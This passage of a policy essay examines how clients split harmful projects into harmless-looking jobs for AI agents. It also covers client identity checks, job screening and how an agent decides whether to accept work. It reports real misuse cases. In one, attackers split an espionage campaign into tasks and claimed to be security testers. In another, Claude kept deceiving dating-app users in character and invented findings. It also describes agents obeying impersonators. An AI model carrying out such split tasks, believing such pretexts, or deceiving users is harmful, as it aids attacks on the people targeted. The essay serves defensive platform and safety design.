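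All three teams also chose projects that divide well. Steinberg and Gal started with about 400 candidates and kept 199, each of which had to reliably produce a working flaw when someone followed the tickets. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it means that 53–86% is not the success rate of harmful software projects in general. Many real projects may be hard to divide, or may need so much coordination that the client gives up.

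The tests also left out most of what surrounds a paid job, including a marketplace record of the client and an owner who might have told the agent to ask questions. The success rates don't account for what a model provider might do afterwards, such as closing the account. None of the tests included Claude Fable, a more recent model to which Anthropic has added stronger safeguards.

In all of these tests, someone who collected the results could recognise the harm. In Zittrain's example they could not, because the collected results are only matched photographs. An agent given the entire order might well take it for honest work, in which case the client would have little need to split it.

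### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented real case. In mid-September 2025, the company discovered that a group was using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

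The attackers' software divided each operation into technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own and handed them to many Claude sessions. It kept the overall plan and collected the results. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. This lie may have mattered as much as the splitting, and the two effects can't be separated in this case.

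No single task revealed the campaign. Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection", but doesn't explain which signal its staff or systems picked up. The attackers were conspicuous, since their software sent several requests per second at its peak. Brown and colleagues write that Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions, but Anthropic's report doesn't describe the discovery that way. Anthropic says that investigators spent ten days after the discovery mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them.

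This is only mildly reassuring for a marketplace. The campaign became visible because it was large and fast, and a client who posted a few jobs a day would not stand out as much. Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It exaggerated findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check everything.

### Incidents since then

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one case that closely resembles the tests, an Iranian group was developing spyware and phishing pages to use against people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the group's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently once the group broke the work into smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for those sessions.

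A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It spread the work over many sessions so that no single session would reveal the purpose, and it also disguised the purpose in other ways. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all, and the group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

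In another case, a buyer in Moscow used Claude to obtain foreign goods, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic found this hard to catch because each request seemed "individually mundane". The account also contained briefings in which the buyer openly described the work as a way around European trade controls, but an agent given only one of the requests would not have seen those briefings.

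Other clients split their work among several AI companies. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which most of the "people" were Claude. In two weeks of April 2026, at least 25,000 users talked to more than 4,700 of these characters. A second company's model suggested replies, and a third's made profile pictures. The studio also paid gig workers per message or call for tasks that AI could not do convincingly, such as live video calls. According to Anthropic, the deception was not visible in any single exchange. In a few cases, such as when a user disclosed a serious illness, Claude identified harm to the user in its reasoning but stayed in character.

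OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that the people OpenAI bans increasingly seem to use several models. For example, an influence operation that was probably Russian used ChatGPT to write video prompts that appeared to be for other companies' models. The 2026 report of the same title adds that such activity seldom stays on one platform. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that high-risk users now stand out by orchestration, which roughly means how well they coordinate the AI's work, rather than by technical skill.

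Some accounts also mix the work of unrelated clients. Anthropic investigated one that relayed tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen customers within days. One customer used Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group of viruses that includes smallpox.

### Thousands of accounts copying a model

The largest coordinated campaigns on record are attempts to copy the AI model itself. Training a model on the answers of a stronger one, called distillation, is a legitimate technique, but Anthropic does not allow others to copy Claude this way without permission. Copying on this scale takes an enormous number of answers, so each request contributes almost nothing.

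Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. On the busiest days, they had nearly 3 million exchanges through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese AI developers, so accounts in the same network may work for different clients. Anthropic competes with these companies, and its report gives totals but not the underlying records.

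Anthropic looks for these networks by checking account metadata, watching for irregular activity, and using software that recognises attempts to extract Claude's abilities. It tries to trace the accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time. This is easier with thousands of accounts than with the few a small split project would need.

The investigation also found that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, had passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days without its customers' knowledge. Anthropic believes one of these customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. This user, who thought Kimi was doing the analysis, had loaded surveillance-camera data about a single person and wanted to know whether that person was behaving abnormally.

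### No known case from a marketplace

None of these incidents involves AI agents hired through a marketplace. In most of them, the people behind the project ran the AI themselves, through accounts they had opened, bought or stolen. The dating-app studio came closest because it paid outsiders for small pieces of work, but it hired people rather than AI agents.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that clients aren't splitting harmful projects among agents. Marketplaces for agents are new and still handle little money, so there may be few cases to find. A model provider would also have trouble recognising a split project, because its customers are the agents' owners, not the client. Company reports can only describe misuse that somebody noticed. Anthropic says it picked its most notable and novel cases, so its report can't show how common split projects are or how many succeed.

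## Checking who the client is

An agent that compares two photographs can't see what the comparison is for, but the platform can ask the client. Banks already ask their customers such questions in know-your-customer checks. Job platforms have adopted the name and part of the method, but they mostly check workers rather than clients.

### What a bank does and what would transfer

A bank's check has four parts. The bank identifies the customer, usually from a passport or similar document. If the customer is a company, the bank also finds out who owns or controls it, and many countries count anyone with a stake of about 25% or more. It then rates the customer's risk, based on factors such as country and line of business. After that, it watches the account and asks questions when the activity doesn't fit the customer, such as when a florist starts receiving large transfers from a shipping company.

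Monitoring customers depends on what they said at the start. The financial app Revolut's help page *Confirm your personal details again* explains that knowing a customer's occupation and account use helps the company spot unusual activity. The freelance marketplace Upwork's *Know Your Customer (KYC) identity information* describes a similar aim, that people should be who they say they are and do what they say they are doing.

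Knowing who the client is does little to show what a project is for. CrowdFlower knew that Google was its customer when crowd workers labelled images for Project Maven, and an identity check would have cleared Google at once. Identity checks help mainly by linking jobs to the same client. If a platform allows each verified person only one account, a client who wants ten accounts has to find ten people. Checks also make bans harder to evade, and they will deter some clients who don't want the work traced to them, though nobody knows how many.

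A platform can learn more from who owns a client than from the name on the account. The name GeoHIVE meant little to Mechanical Turk workers until they found that a defence contractor was behind it.

For split projects, the client's stated purpose is probably the most useful part of the check, because the platform can test the jobs against it. Suppose the client in Zittrain's example says it is building a family photo album. The pictures should then show birthdays and holidays, and a few hundred pictures of one crowd in one street would contradict the story. Without a stated purpose, the platform might have no reason to question the same pictures. A careful client would choose a better lie, such as reuniting families after a disaster. The platform could then ask which relief organisation it was and contact that organisation directly, because a false purpose is harder to maintain when the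 client also has to prove its identity.

Job platforms may have much less time to check a client than banks do. A bank may watch an account for years, but a client may need a marketplace for only one afternoon. Some of the crowdturfing campaigns that Wang and colleagues studied were mostly over within an hour, so a check that starts after a client's first unusual week would often be too late.

### Whom the marketplace laws identify

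Laws in the European Union and the United States require some online marketplaces to identify their users. None of the three that might seem to cover job platforms requires a platform to find out who the client is.

The broadest such rule is the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union, 2022). Article 30 requires platforms where consumers buy from traders to collect information from each trader before the trader can offer products or services to consumers in the EU. This includes the trader's name, contact details, payment account, any trade-register number, and an identity document or its electronic equivalent. The trader must also promise to offer only what EU law allows. The platform must make its "best efforts" to check that all this is reliable, and must suspend traders who don't correct mistakes.

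On a job platform, the trader is the freelancer or agent owner who sells the work. The client is the buyer, and Article 30 doesn't require platforms to collect a buyer's identity. The law firm Freshfields points out that these rules cover only marketplaces where businesses sell to consumers, so the article doesn't apply to a platform that serves only business clients. Small firms are also exempt unless their platforms are very large. The EU generally counts a firm as small if it has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million, which probably describes most new agent marketplaces.

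The rules give the client information about the worker, but give the worker nothing comparable about the client. *The Digital Services Act*, a guide from the CCPC, the Irish regulator that enforces this article for platforms based in Ireland, explains that buyers must be able to see a trader's contact details, business registration and promise to comply.

The EU's tax-reporting rules for platforms, known as DAC7, have the same gap. The rules, set out in the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2021/514* (2021), make platforms tell tax authorities what their sellers earn. A seller is a user who carries out the paid activity, including task-based work at another user's request. The platform collects an individual seller's name, address, tax number and date of birth, but nothing about the user who made the request. People who sell a few goods are exempt, but the exemption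 doesn't cover services. A platform would therefore have to report an EU resident who earned a few cents comparing photographs, but not the client who ordered comparisons with 72 million faces.

If an AI agent does the job, the report may not include even the worker. DAC7 defines a personal service as work "performed by one or more individuals", and it is unclear whether an agent working alone would count. The directive dates from 2021 and was probably not written with software that takes paid jobs in mind.

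The third law, the US INFORM Consumers Act, doesn't cover jobs. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says it applies to new or unused consumer products and aims to deter the sale of stolen, counterfeit or unsafe goods. Marketplaces must collect and verify the bank, contact and tax details of high-volume sellers, which Shopify's *Understanding the INFORM Consumers Act* defines as those with at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within twelve months. The FTC brought its first case under the Act against the shopping site Temu, according to Mondaq's *Amidst Scrutiny of E-Commerce Platforms, FTC Brings First INFORM Consumers Act Case*.

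Seller records can still help an investigation. If they identify the owner of an agent that worked on part of a harmful project, that owner may have kept the brief and the files. But the Digital Services Act requires the platform to delete its information about a trader six months after its relationship with the trader ends.

These laws also affect what client checks would cost a platform. Pinsent Masons' *KYC* (2024), a law firm's analysis, notes that platforms can build their Digital Services Act checks on the processes they already have for DAC7. Checking clients would be a separate expense, and a platform has little reason to take it on voluntarily when its competitors don't.

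### What job platforms ask of each side

Some freelance platforms check clients, though usually later and less often than they check workers. Upwork decides when to ask a client to verify their identity. Fiverr's *Verify your identity* says that opening an account requires no verification, but that some customers may need it. A 2024 version of Freelancer.com's *KYC Requirements* "advises" users to complete a check before using the site.

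Marketplaces for agents ask clients even less about who they are. KlawWorker (*Terms & Conditions*, 2026) is a small site where agents hire people. Circle's *Agent Marketplace* is a catalogue of services that agents can buy through the x402 payment protocol.

| Platform | What the client must show | What the worker or seller must show |
|---|---|---|
| Upwork | When asked, any of: government ID, a selfie or video call, a phone number, a location | Much the same, when asked; being new is one of the triggers |
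| Fiverr | Nothing to open an account; a later check for some customers | At least a phone number and a security question; ID for those who sell professionally |
| Freelancer.com (2024) | No fixed requirement, only advice to verify | The same advice; companies may have to verify when they withdraw earnings |
| KlawWorker | An access token and enough money for the job | An email address, proof of being a live person, or government ID, depending on the level |
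| Circle | No account needed | A payout wallet that passes continuous sanctions checks |

Upwork has the most demanding client check of the five, but it can come late. Clients have seven days to respond to a verification request, after which Upwork may put the account on hold. They can also hire before Upwork has verified their payment method. Upwork tells freelancers that it can't pay them until verification succeeds, and lets them decide whether to risk starting early. That is reasonable for a designer with a month-long contract, but an agent that finishes in two minutes could deliver the work long before anyone had checked the client.

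Checks on workers are also weaker than they appear. Fiverr requires all freelancers to verify their information, but its *How to verify your personal and business information* shows that the process depends on what they declare. Those who say Fiverr is a side activity complete it with a phone number and a security question, though Fiverr may separately ask them for ID. The company also warns that it can't guarantee verified freelancers are who they claim to be.

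The imbalance between what workers and clients reveal about themselves is starkest on RentAHuman. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 listings from a snapshot taken on 31 May 2026, all but one of them from that site. In 30.9% of the listings, clients asked workers for something that identified them, though not necessarily a passport. Workers learned little about the clients in return. The site's client labels did not show who was behind a job, and two listings under the same display name could have come from different clients.

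RentAHuman has better information about clients than it shows to workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* explains that the site's server assigns each client an identifier based on whether they logged in through a browser, an access key or a tool connection built for agents. Clients can't choose this identifier. The site could publish the login method in plain words with almost no effort, though this still wouldn't tell a worker who the client was.

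A few platforms do things differently. Work for Impact, a freelance site, says in *Why do we verify our users' identities?* that it verifies all its users, including clients. If so, checking every client is possible, at least on a small site. AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn* describes a job board that instead holds the client's payment in escrow and takes a stake from the working agent. Escrow protects the worker from a client who won't pay, but it doesn't deter a harmful client who pays on time.

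### What model providers and cloud companies ask

OpenAI began asking some organisations for ID in 2025. Singh reported in the Business Standard that the company wanted to reduce unsafe use of its models and planned to let each ID verify one organisation every 90 days.

OpenAI's current *API Organization Verification* describes two checks that the company may require before giving access to certain products or models. A business may have to provide its legal name, address, and registration or tax number, and describe its activities or intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may compare these details with official records and screen the business for risk. An individual needs an original government ID and sometimes a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. Some programmes also require a separate review.

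Below that level, the checks are light. According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, a customer must verify a phone number to get a first API key, the code that lets a program use OpenAI's models. A new ChatGPT account doesn't require phone verification. Customers who fail the fuller check keep the access they already had.

OpenAI's check covers both identity and purpose, which makes it closer to a bank's check than anything the job platforms publish. It works best when the harmful client runs the AI directly, as the groups in most of Anthropic's reported cases did. On a marketplace, an agent's owner can truthfully give the intended use as "running an agent for hire" and pass the check, but OpenAI learns nothing about the strangers who send the jobs.

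A provider could close part of that gap by requiring owners who hire out their agents to strangers to check their own clients. The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for the cloud industry in January 2024. American companies that rent out computing power would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. The owner of an agent for hire is like a reseller, since strangers use the model through the owner's account. But the proposal concerned rented computers, so it would not by itself require anyone to identify the client of a two-cent job.

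### When the client is an agent

A client agent has no identity documents of its own, so someone has to link it to a person or company accountable for it. One way to do this is with a signed credential. A bank, a platform or another trusted issuer checks who the owner is and signs a digital statement linking the owner to a cryptographic key. The agent signs each job it posts with the matching secret key. The platform can then confirm that the job came from that agent and that the issuer still vouches for its owner. The platform doesn't need to know the owner's name, as long as the issuer will reveal it under a court order.

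The blockchain identities common on agent marketplaces don't show who the client is. A signature from a wallet proves only that somebody controls the wallet, and the owner of an ERC-8004 identity can transfer it to someone else.

Even a valid credential can lead to the wrong person if someone else takes control of the agent. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had their own email accounts and chat access. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some were vulnerable to impersonation. In one case, a researcher with no authority over an agent asked it to hide a secret from its owner, and the agent ended up resetting its own email program. The setup did not follow the software makers' security advice, so the study shows that these failures can happen but not how often they do.

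*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* raises the possibility that an attacker could plant instructions in something an agent reads and get it to post harmful jobs on a job market in its owner's name. The researchers found no example of this on RentAHuman. If it happened, a credential would lead an investigator to the owner, who could truthfully say they hadn't ordered the job. It therefore matters both who the owner is and whether they approved this kind of job, with a spending limit and an expiry date.

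Payment companies are building similar systems for online shopping. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, lets a merchant check from a signature that Visa has approved an agent. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed "mandates" to record what a person has allowed an agent to buy. Both could help a job platform find out who is behind a payment. But they were designed to prevent fraud against shoppers and merchants, and a client who willingly pays for a harmful job isn't defrauding anyone.

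Such credentials would be more useful if they followed common standards, since a job platform can't be expected to handle a different credential from every payment firm. Shapira and colleagues report that the US standards agency NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, whose priorities include agent identity, authorisation and security.

### How identity checks fail

The easiest way around an identity check is to use someone else's identity. Fiverr's outside contractor checks that an ID looks official and that a selfie is authentic, and compares the two faces. This should stop many people who have only a stolen document, but not a client who pays a willing person to take the selfie and hand over the account. Clients on RentAHuman were already advertising for people to create accounts.

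Front companies are harder to deal with because their documents may be genuine. A business register confirms that a company exists, but it may reveal little about what the company does or who gives it instructions. The client can also place jobs through a legitimate contractor. Premise Data, for example, was a real company with commercial customers, so checking the company would not have shown which of its errands were for the military. A platform would have to ask intermediaries whom they were working for, and many would refuse to say for ordinary business reasons.

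Honest people also fail these checks. OpenAI accepts only physical ID from countries it supports, and rejects scans and digital licences. Its staff can't override a result. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user failed the check because of a language mismatch in the document reading, and learned that support could not reset it or allow a second attempt. A newer OpenAI page mentions retries and appeals for some checks, so this may have improved.

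Identity checks are harder to pass for people without a passport or a fixed address. Upwork accepts documents for refugees and asylum seekers, but most of its accepted IDs must show an address, and the country on the ID must match the one on the profile. Some new freelancers on Fiverr also have to pay a fee for the check, according to Fiverr's *Verifying your identity as a new freelancer*. These examples mostly concern workers, but applying the same checks to every client would also shut out some people with harmless jobs, such as translating a letter.

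Every check also creates records that someone could steal or misuse. Upwork deletes its own copy of an ID after 30 days, but its verification contractor may keep the ID image for a year and the selfie for three. Fiverr keeps copies for 30 days and then retains a few details, including a hashed ID number, a scrambled version that lets the company recognise the same document later. This is a sensible compromise, because the platform can spot a returning banned client without keeping a copy of the passport.

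Zittrain's example shows the risk of identifying clients. A human rights group might hire agents to match photographs of people who disappeared in custody. If the platform had the names of the group's members, the government responsible for the disappearances could demand them. An identity rule meant to catch harmful clients could therefore endanger legitimate ones, so a platform should keep only the client information it needs and, where possible, let an outside issuer hold the names.

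### Matching the check to the work

These costs make it hard to justify a full check on every client. Tiered checks are a reasonable compromise, and several companies already use them. KlawWorker has three levels of verification for workers, from an email address to government ID, and lets clients require a higher level for a particular job. OpenAI asks for more verification before it gives access to certain products. A job platform could use tiered checks for clients too.

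| Kind of work | What the client provides | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|
| Small one-off jobs on harmless material, such as reformatting a public table | A contact address and a working payment method | Keeps a record of the job |
| Large batches or regular work | A verified name and phone number, and a short statement of purpose | Allows one account per client and compares new jobs with the purpose |
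| Work involving identifiable people, private places or other people's computer systems | ID or company registration, the people in control, and some evidence for the purpose | Has a member of staff review the client before the first job goes out |
| Work for which model providers require special approval | Proof of that approval and a named person who answers for the project | Accepts only jobs that fit the approved purpose |

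The scheme above sets tiers by the kind of material involved and how much work the client has ordered, which are easier to see than how dangerous a job is. Tiers based on how dangerous each job looks would fail against a split project, where each job looks safe. Zittrain's client would be in the third tier from the first job because it involves comparing two faces, even though the question sounds harmless. The platform would not have to guess that the people in the photographs were protesters before asking who the client was.

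Limits on volume are easier to evade. Bank customers have long split large deposits into smaller ones to stay below reporting thresholds, and a client could spread a batch over several accounts to stay below a volume limit. The platform should count a client's total work over months and should not publish the exact limit. These measures don't detect work the client sends to other platforms.

On encrypted marketplaces such as OKX's, the platform may not see the photographs. The client would then have to declare what kind of material the job involves, and the agent would check the files against that declaration when they arrived. If the client declared a public data table but sent photographs of faces, the agent could stop and report the mismatch.

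A scheme like this would need an exception for emergencies. A week-long review would have been too slow for the Red Cross after Hurricane Katrina. The identity check need not take long, since Upwork says it verifies most freelancers within minutes if their documents are clear. Establishing the project's purpose might take days. A platform could let a known relief organisation start immediately, with initial limits on what it can order, and finish the review while the work is under way.

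None of this would require clients to give workers their names. The platform might tell the agent only that it has verified the client as a relief organisation and that the photographs should show people separated by a storm. The agent would still have to decide whether the job fits, but it would have a description to compare it with.

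## Deciding whether to accept a single job

Even after a platform has checked the client, an agent must decide whether to accept each job, often within seconds and with nobody watching. It can accept the job, offer to do part of it, ask its owner to decide, or decline. The platform makes a similar decision earlier, when it chooses whether to publish the job. Neither can detect a split project from one harmless-looking piece, but a careful decision can still stop openly abusive jobs and get clients to give an explanation that their later jobs may contradict.

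### Automatic screening

The check that takes the least effort is to have software scan each job before any worker sees it. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* tested seven simple rules on the 303 RentAHuman jobs. Each rule checks for certain wording or compares numbers, such as the pay, with a threshold.

| What the rule looks for | Jobs flagged | Abusive jobs among them |
|---|---|---|
| Many places at low pay | 35 | 34 |
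| Contact or payment outside the platform | 18 | 18 |
| Requests to create accounts | 8 | 8 |
| Campaigns to gain social media followers | 5 | 5 |
| Shared login details | 4 | 4 |
| Secrecy or impersonation | 2 | 2 |
| Help with login codes | 1 | 1 |
| Any of the seven | 52 | 51 |

The rules caught every job that the researchers considered abusive and wrongly flagged only one other, about 0.4% of the honest jobs. They would probably do much worse on new jobs, because the researchers wrote them after labelling the jobs and then tested them on the same jobs. The researchers say this order kept the rules from influencing the labels, but it let the labels influence the rules. The labels were not fully independent of the rules either, since the researchers decided that two borderline jobs were abusive after the rules had flagged them. They also did not count obvious spam and test posts as false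 alarms.

None of the rules tests for reconnaissance, the largest class of abuse in the study. They must have caught those jobs through some other feature, which the next client's reconnaissance job may not have. The most productive rule, which flags jobs offering many places at low pay, would also flag many honest jobs on a marketplace built for small jobs. The researchers attribute the low error rate to how crude the abuse was, and expect skilled clients to get past the rules.

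False alarms also matter more where abuse is rarer. About one job in six on RentAHuman was abusive by this count. If only 20 jobs in 10,000 were harmful and the rules performed just as well, they would flag those 20 and about 40 honest ones, so two thirds of the flags would be wrong. A platform should therefore use such rules to choose which jobs a person reviews, not to ban clients automatically. Reviewers will sometimes disagree, as the study's two researchers initially did on 24 of the 303 jobs.

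### Whose instructions the agent is following

A job that passes the screen reaches the agent as text, much of it instructions. Model providers publish rules about whose instructions their models should follow. They wrote these rules mainly for people who use a company's AI product, so the rules don't fit a marketplace client well.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, names three main parties: Anthropic, operators and users. Operators build products or agents on Claude, and Claude should trust them roughly as it would an employer. Users talk to what operators build, and Claude should trust them as it would ordinary members of the public. Operators can restrict what users may do, or give them as much trust as operators have. Claude should treat instructions from anyone else, such as the writer of a document it reads or an AI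 agent in neither role, as information rather than orders. These roles depend on someone's place in the conversation, so Claude should treat a client the same way whether it is a person or an agent.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (2025), similarly ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Attached files, quoted text and the output of software tools have no authority unless someone higher in this ranking grants it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* add that a model may sometimes follow instructions in tool output if this is plainly what the user wants.

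In both schemes the agent's owner is the operator or developer. The client's role depends on how the owner has set up the agent. If the owner's software passes the client's messages to the model as user messages, the client is a user whom the agent should normally obey. If the agent uses a tool to fetch jobs from the marketplace, the brief is only tool output and the client is an outsider.

When an agent is deciding whether to accept a job, it makes more sense for it to treat the client as an outsider. The owner decides what work the agent takes, so a claim in the brief that "this job is already approved" should have no effect on the decision. The owner can instruct the agent to follow the brief within set limits once it has accepted the job. If the owner doesn't make this clear, the agent may take orders from a stranger before agreeing to work for them.

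### What the model makers expect from a single answer

OpenAI's published red lines forbid the use of its models for persecution or mass surveillance, which would rule out the project in Zittrain's example. But an agent can apply them only if it knows about the project, and OpenAI accepts that it often won't. When a user supplies material and asks the model to transform or analyse it, the 2025 *Model Spec* tells the model to assume that the user has the right to provide it. OpenAI leaves much of the resulting misuse to account monitoring and other safeguards because the model will "often not have sufficient context at its disposal", and an agent given one small job from a split project has especially little.

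Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should never ask what a user intends as a way of deciding whether to refuse. If a request is ambiguous and nothing else forbids it, the model should assume good intentions and comply. In one of OpenAI's examples, someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb. The model should calculate the volume, and asking whether the person plans to build a bomb is marked as a violation.

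This rule makes sense in a chat, where most such questions come from curious people who would resent being asked why they want to know. It suits paid work for strangers less well. OpenAI put it in a section that developers can't override, so an owner couldn't tell the agent to ignore it. But the owner or the platform could ask for the client's purpose on a form before the model reads the job. The model would then have the answer without asking, and under the same section, it should refuse if the client reveals an illegal aim.

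OpenAI has updated the document several times since then, and reorganised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision adds guidance on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions. That could help an agent that keeps records of past jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the reorganised version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. An owner should check the current wording before relying on the agent to question clients,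 or taking its silence as a sign that a job is acceptable.

Anthropic relies more on having Claude weigh the circumstances, including how likely a request is to lead to harm, how bad and how reversible the harm would be, and how directly Claude would cause it. A stated reason can make Claude more or less willing to help, though Claude should remember that people sometimes pose as professionals to get around its safeguards. Anthropic also reminds Claude that it isn't the only safeguard against misuse.

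Neither company promises that its models always behave as described. Anthropic also says on its *Claude’s Constitution* page that the document covers the main, generally available Claude models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

### One answer for everyone who might send the job

Since Claude usually can't verify who is asking, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might send the same message in the same situation and choose the response that works best overall. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine even if most senders intend harm, because the answer could do little damage.

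For example, suppose 10,000 clients ask an agent to match photographs of faces, and 20 of them are malicious. All the numbers here are invented. Refusing the job costs an honest client $5 in lost value. Asking a question first costs an honest client 50 cents on average, including the delay and the loss to the few who give up. Each malicious client who gets the work done causes $2,000 of harm, and asking a question deters or exposes 30% of malicious clients.

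| Response to all 10,000 | Cost to 9,980 honest clients | Harm from 20 malicious clients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | $0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Ask, then accept if the answer is plausible | $4,990 | $28,000 | $32,990 |
| Refuse | $49,900 | $0 | $49,900 |

Asking costs the least here, but only by a small margin. With 5 malicious clients instead of 20, accepting everyone would cost about $10,000 and asking about $12,000. With 20 malicious clients and harm above roughly $3,200 each, refusing everyone would be best. Nobody knows the real numbers for any marketplace, so the method can't produce a precise answer, but an owner who uses it has to state the assumptions behind the agent's policy.

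Under these assumptions, asking a question can be the best response only if the share of malicious clients it stops is larger than the cost of asking divided by the cost of refusing. In the example, that ratio is $0.50 divided by $5, or 10%. If questions stop fewer than one in ten malicious clients, the agent should either accept or refuse, depending on how much harm is at stake.

This reasoning can fail when a project is split into small jobs. Suppose each malicious client divides the $2,000 of harm evenly over 1,000 jobs. An agent that considers only its own job counts $2 of harm from each malicious client. Accepting then seems to cost $40 in total, while asking costs about $5,000, so the agent accepts. It would make the same decision for every piece, and the whole project would be completed.

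The solution is to count clients instead of jobs. Copies of one model with the same instructions will mostly decide alike, so their shared policy could determine whether the client gets all 1,000 pieces. The harm to weigh is therefore that of the whole project. The drawbacks of asking and refusing should also be counted per client, which favours asking each client once at the start and keeping the answer, rather than asking again with every two-cent job. This argument is weaker if the client can easily find another model that accepts everything. In that case, the table also overstates what asking and refusing achieve.

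### Questions worth asking

Lawyers have long faced clients who might use their work for a crime, and their professional rules differ from OpenAI's 2025 rules on asking questions. In August 2023 the American Bar Association amended its model ethics rules to require lawyers to look into the facts of each case before accepting it and to keep assessing those facts afterwards. The rules bind lawyers only in states that adopt them. The depth of the inquiry depends on the risk. A lawyer should consider who the client is and who owns it, how well the lawyer knows the client, what work the client wants, which countries are involved, and where the money comes from and goes.

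Under the association's guidance, a lawyer should ordinarily turn down work if the client withholds information needed to judge whether a deal is legal. A lawyer who still has some doubts after a reasonable inquiry can go ahead if the work seems unlikely to further a crime. But a lawyer can't avoid asking questions in order to remain ignorant.

An agent can't spend an hour on a job that pays two cents, and it has no professional body to answer to. But it can follow the same approach of asking more questions when the stakes are higher, and it can also use the tiers for client checks to decide which jobs need questions.

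Good questions have specific answers. "Is this for a lawful purpose?" is nearly useless because every client will say yes. The table shows better questions for the photograph job if the client claims to be reuniting families after a storm.

| Question | What the agent or platform can check now | What could contradict the answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Whom is the work for? | Whether the relief organisation confirms it | Jobs for an unrelated customer |
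| Who is in the photographs, and where did they come from? | Whether the places and dates fit the storm | Pictures of people far from the storm |
| What happens after a match? | Whether the organisation has a way to contact families | A request for home addresses or employers |
| About how many comparisons will there be? | Whether the number suits the size of the disaster | A total many times higher |
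| Is this part of a larger project? | Whether the client can describe the other parts | Jobs that don't fit the description |

The agent should ask only for the information it needs, since honest clients often have good reasons for confidentiality. An answer like "I can't tell you the product's name, but here is the kind of data and who will see it" is still useful. An agent that treated every confidential detail as suspicious would turn away a large share of honest business. If the platform has already checked the client's purpose, it can give the agent a summary so the agent doesn't need to ask.

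### Clients who lie

One objection to asking the client questions is that a malicious client will lie. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and Claude kept working. Language models make it easy to write a fluent answer, and an agent that believes any fluent answer may be worse than one that doesn't ask, because the answer makes the job look checked.

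A client's description of a project is useful even if it's false, because it stays on record and later jobs may contradict it. If a client says the project needs 200 comparisons from one storm, a later order for 20,000 from a different city is suspicious. Had the client given no number, the larger order might have looked like ordinary growth. Something similar happened by chance on Mechanical Turk, where Kauffman grew suspicious of GeoHIVE because images of border crossings didn't fit with the whales and tortoises in earlier jobs.

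Asking clients what a job is for only works if somebody keeps the answers and compares them with later jobs. An agent that starts each job with no memory can't do this, so its owner or the platform has to. The answers must also be specific enough to turn out false, since "research" could describe almost any job. The client must also return under the same account, or under accounts that the platform can link. This method won't catch a client who needs only one job and lies convincingly about it.

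Questions probably work better against careless clients than careful ones, but many clients are careless. The buyer in Moscow whom Anthropic investigated had openly described the work as a way around trade controls in other files on the same account. Such a client might well reveal the purpose when asked, or give two agents different answers. A platform could fairly easily test whether this happens often enough to clear a threshold like the 10% in the example. It could ask a random half of its clients for a purpose and compare how many clients in each half later turn out to be abusive.

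### Whether agents ask without being told

Agents probably won't ask these questions unless someone builds them into the process. Research on clarifying questions mostly concerns ambiguous requests, where an assistant can't tell which of several things the user wants. In the photograph job, the agent knows exactly what to do but not why, so a system trained to ask when instructions are unclear would have no reason to ask.

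The 2026 tests of split work don't settle the matter either. They included no owner who might have told the agent to ask questions, so they measured how often agents refused but not how much harm good questions would have prevented. The closest evidence is from MOSAIC-Bench, where models reviewing code approved fewer flawed changes when told to think like an attacker. This suggests that models are better at inferring a hidden purpose when told to look for one.

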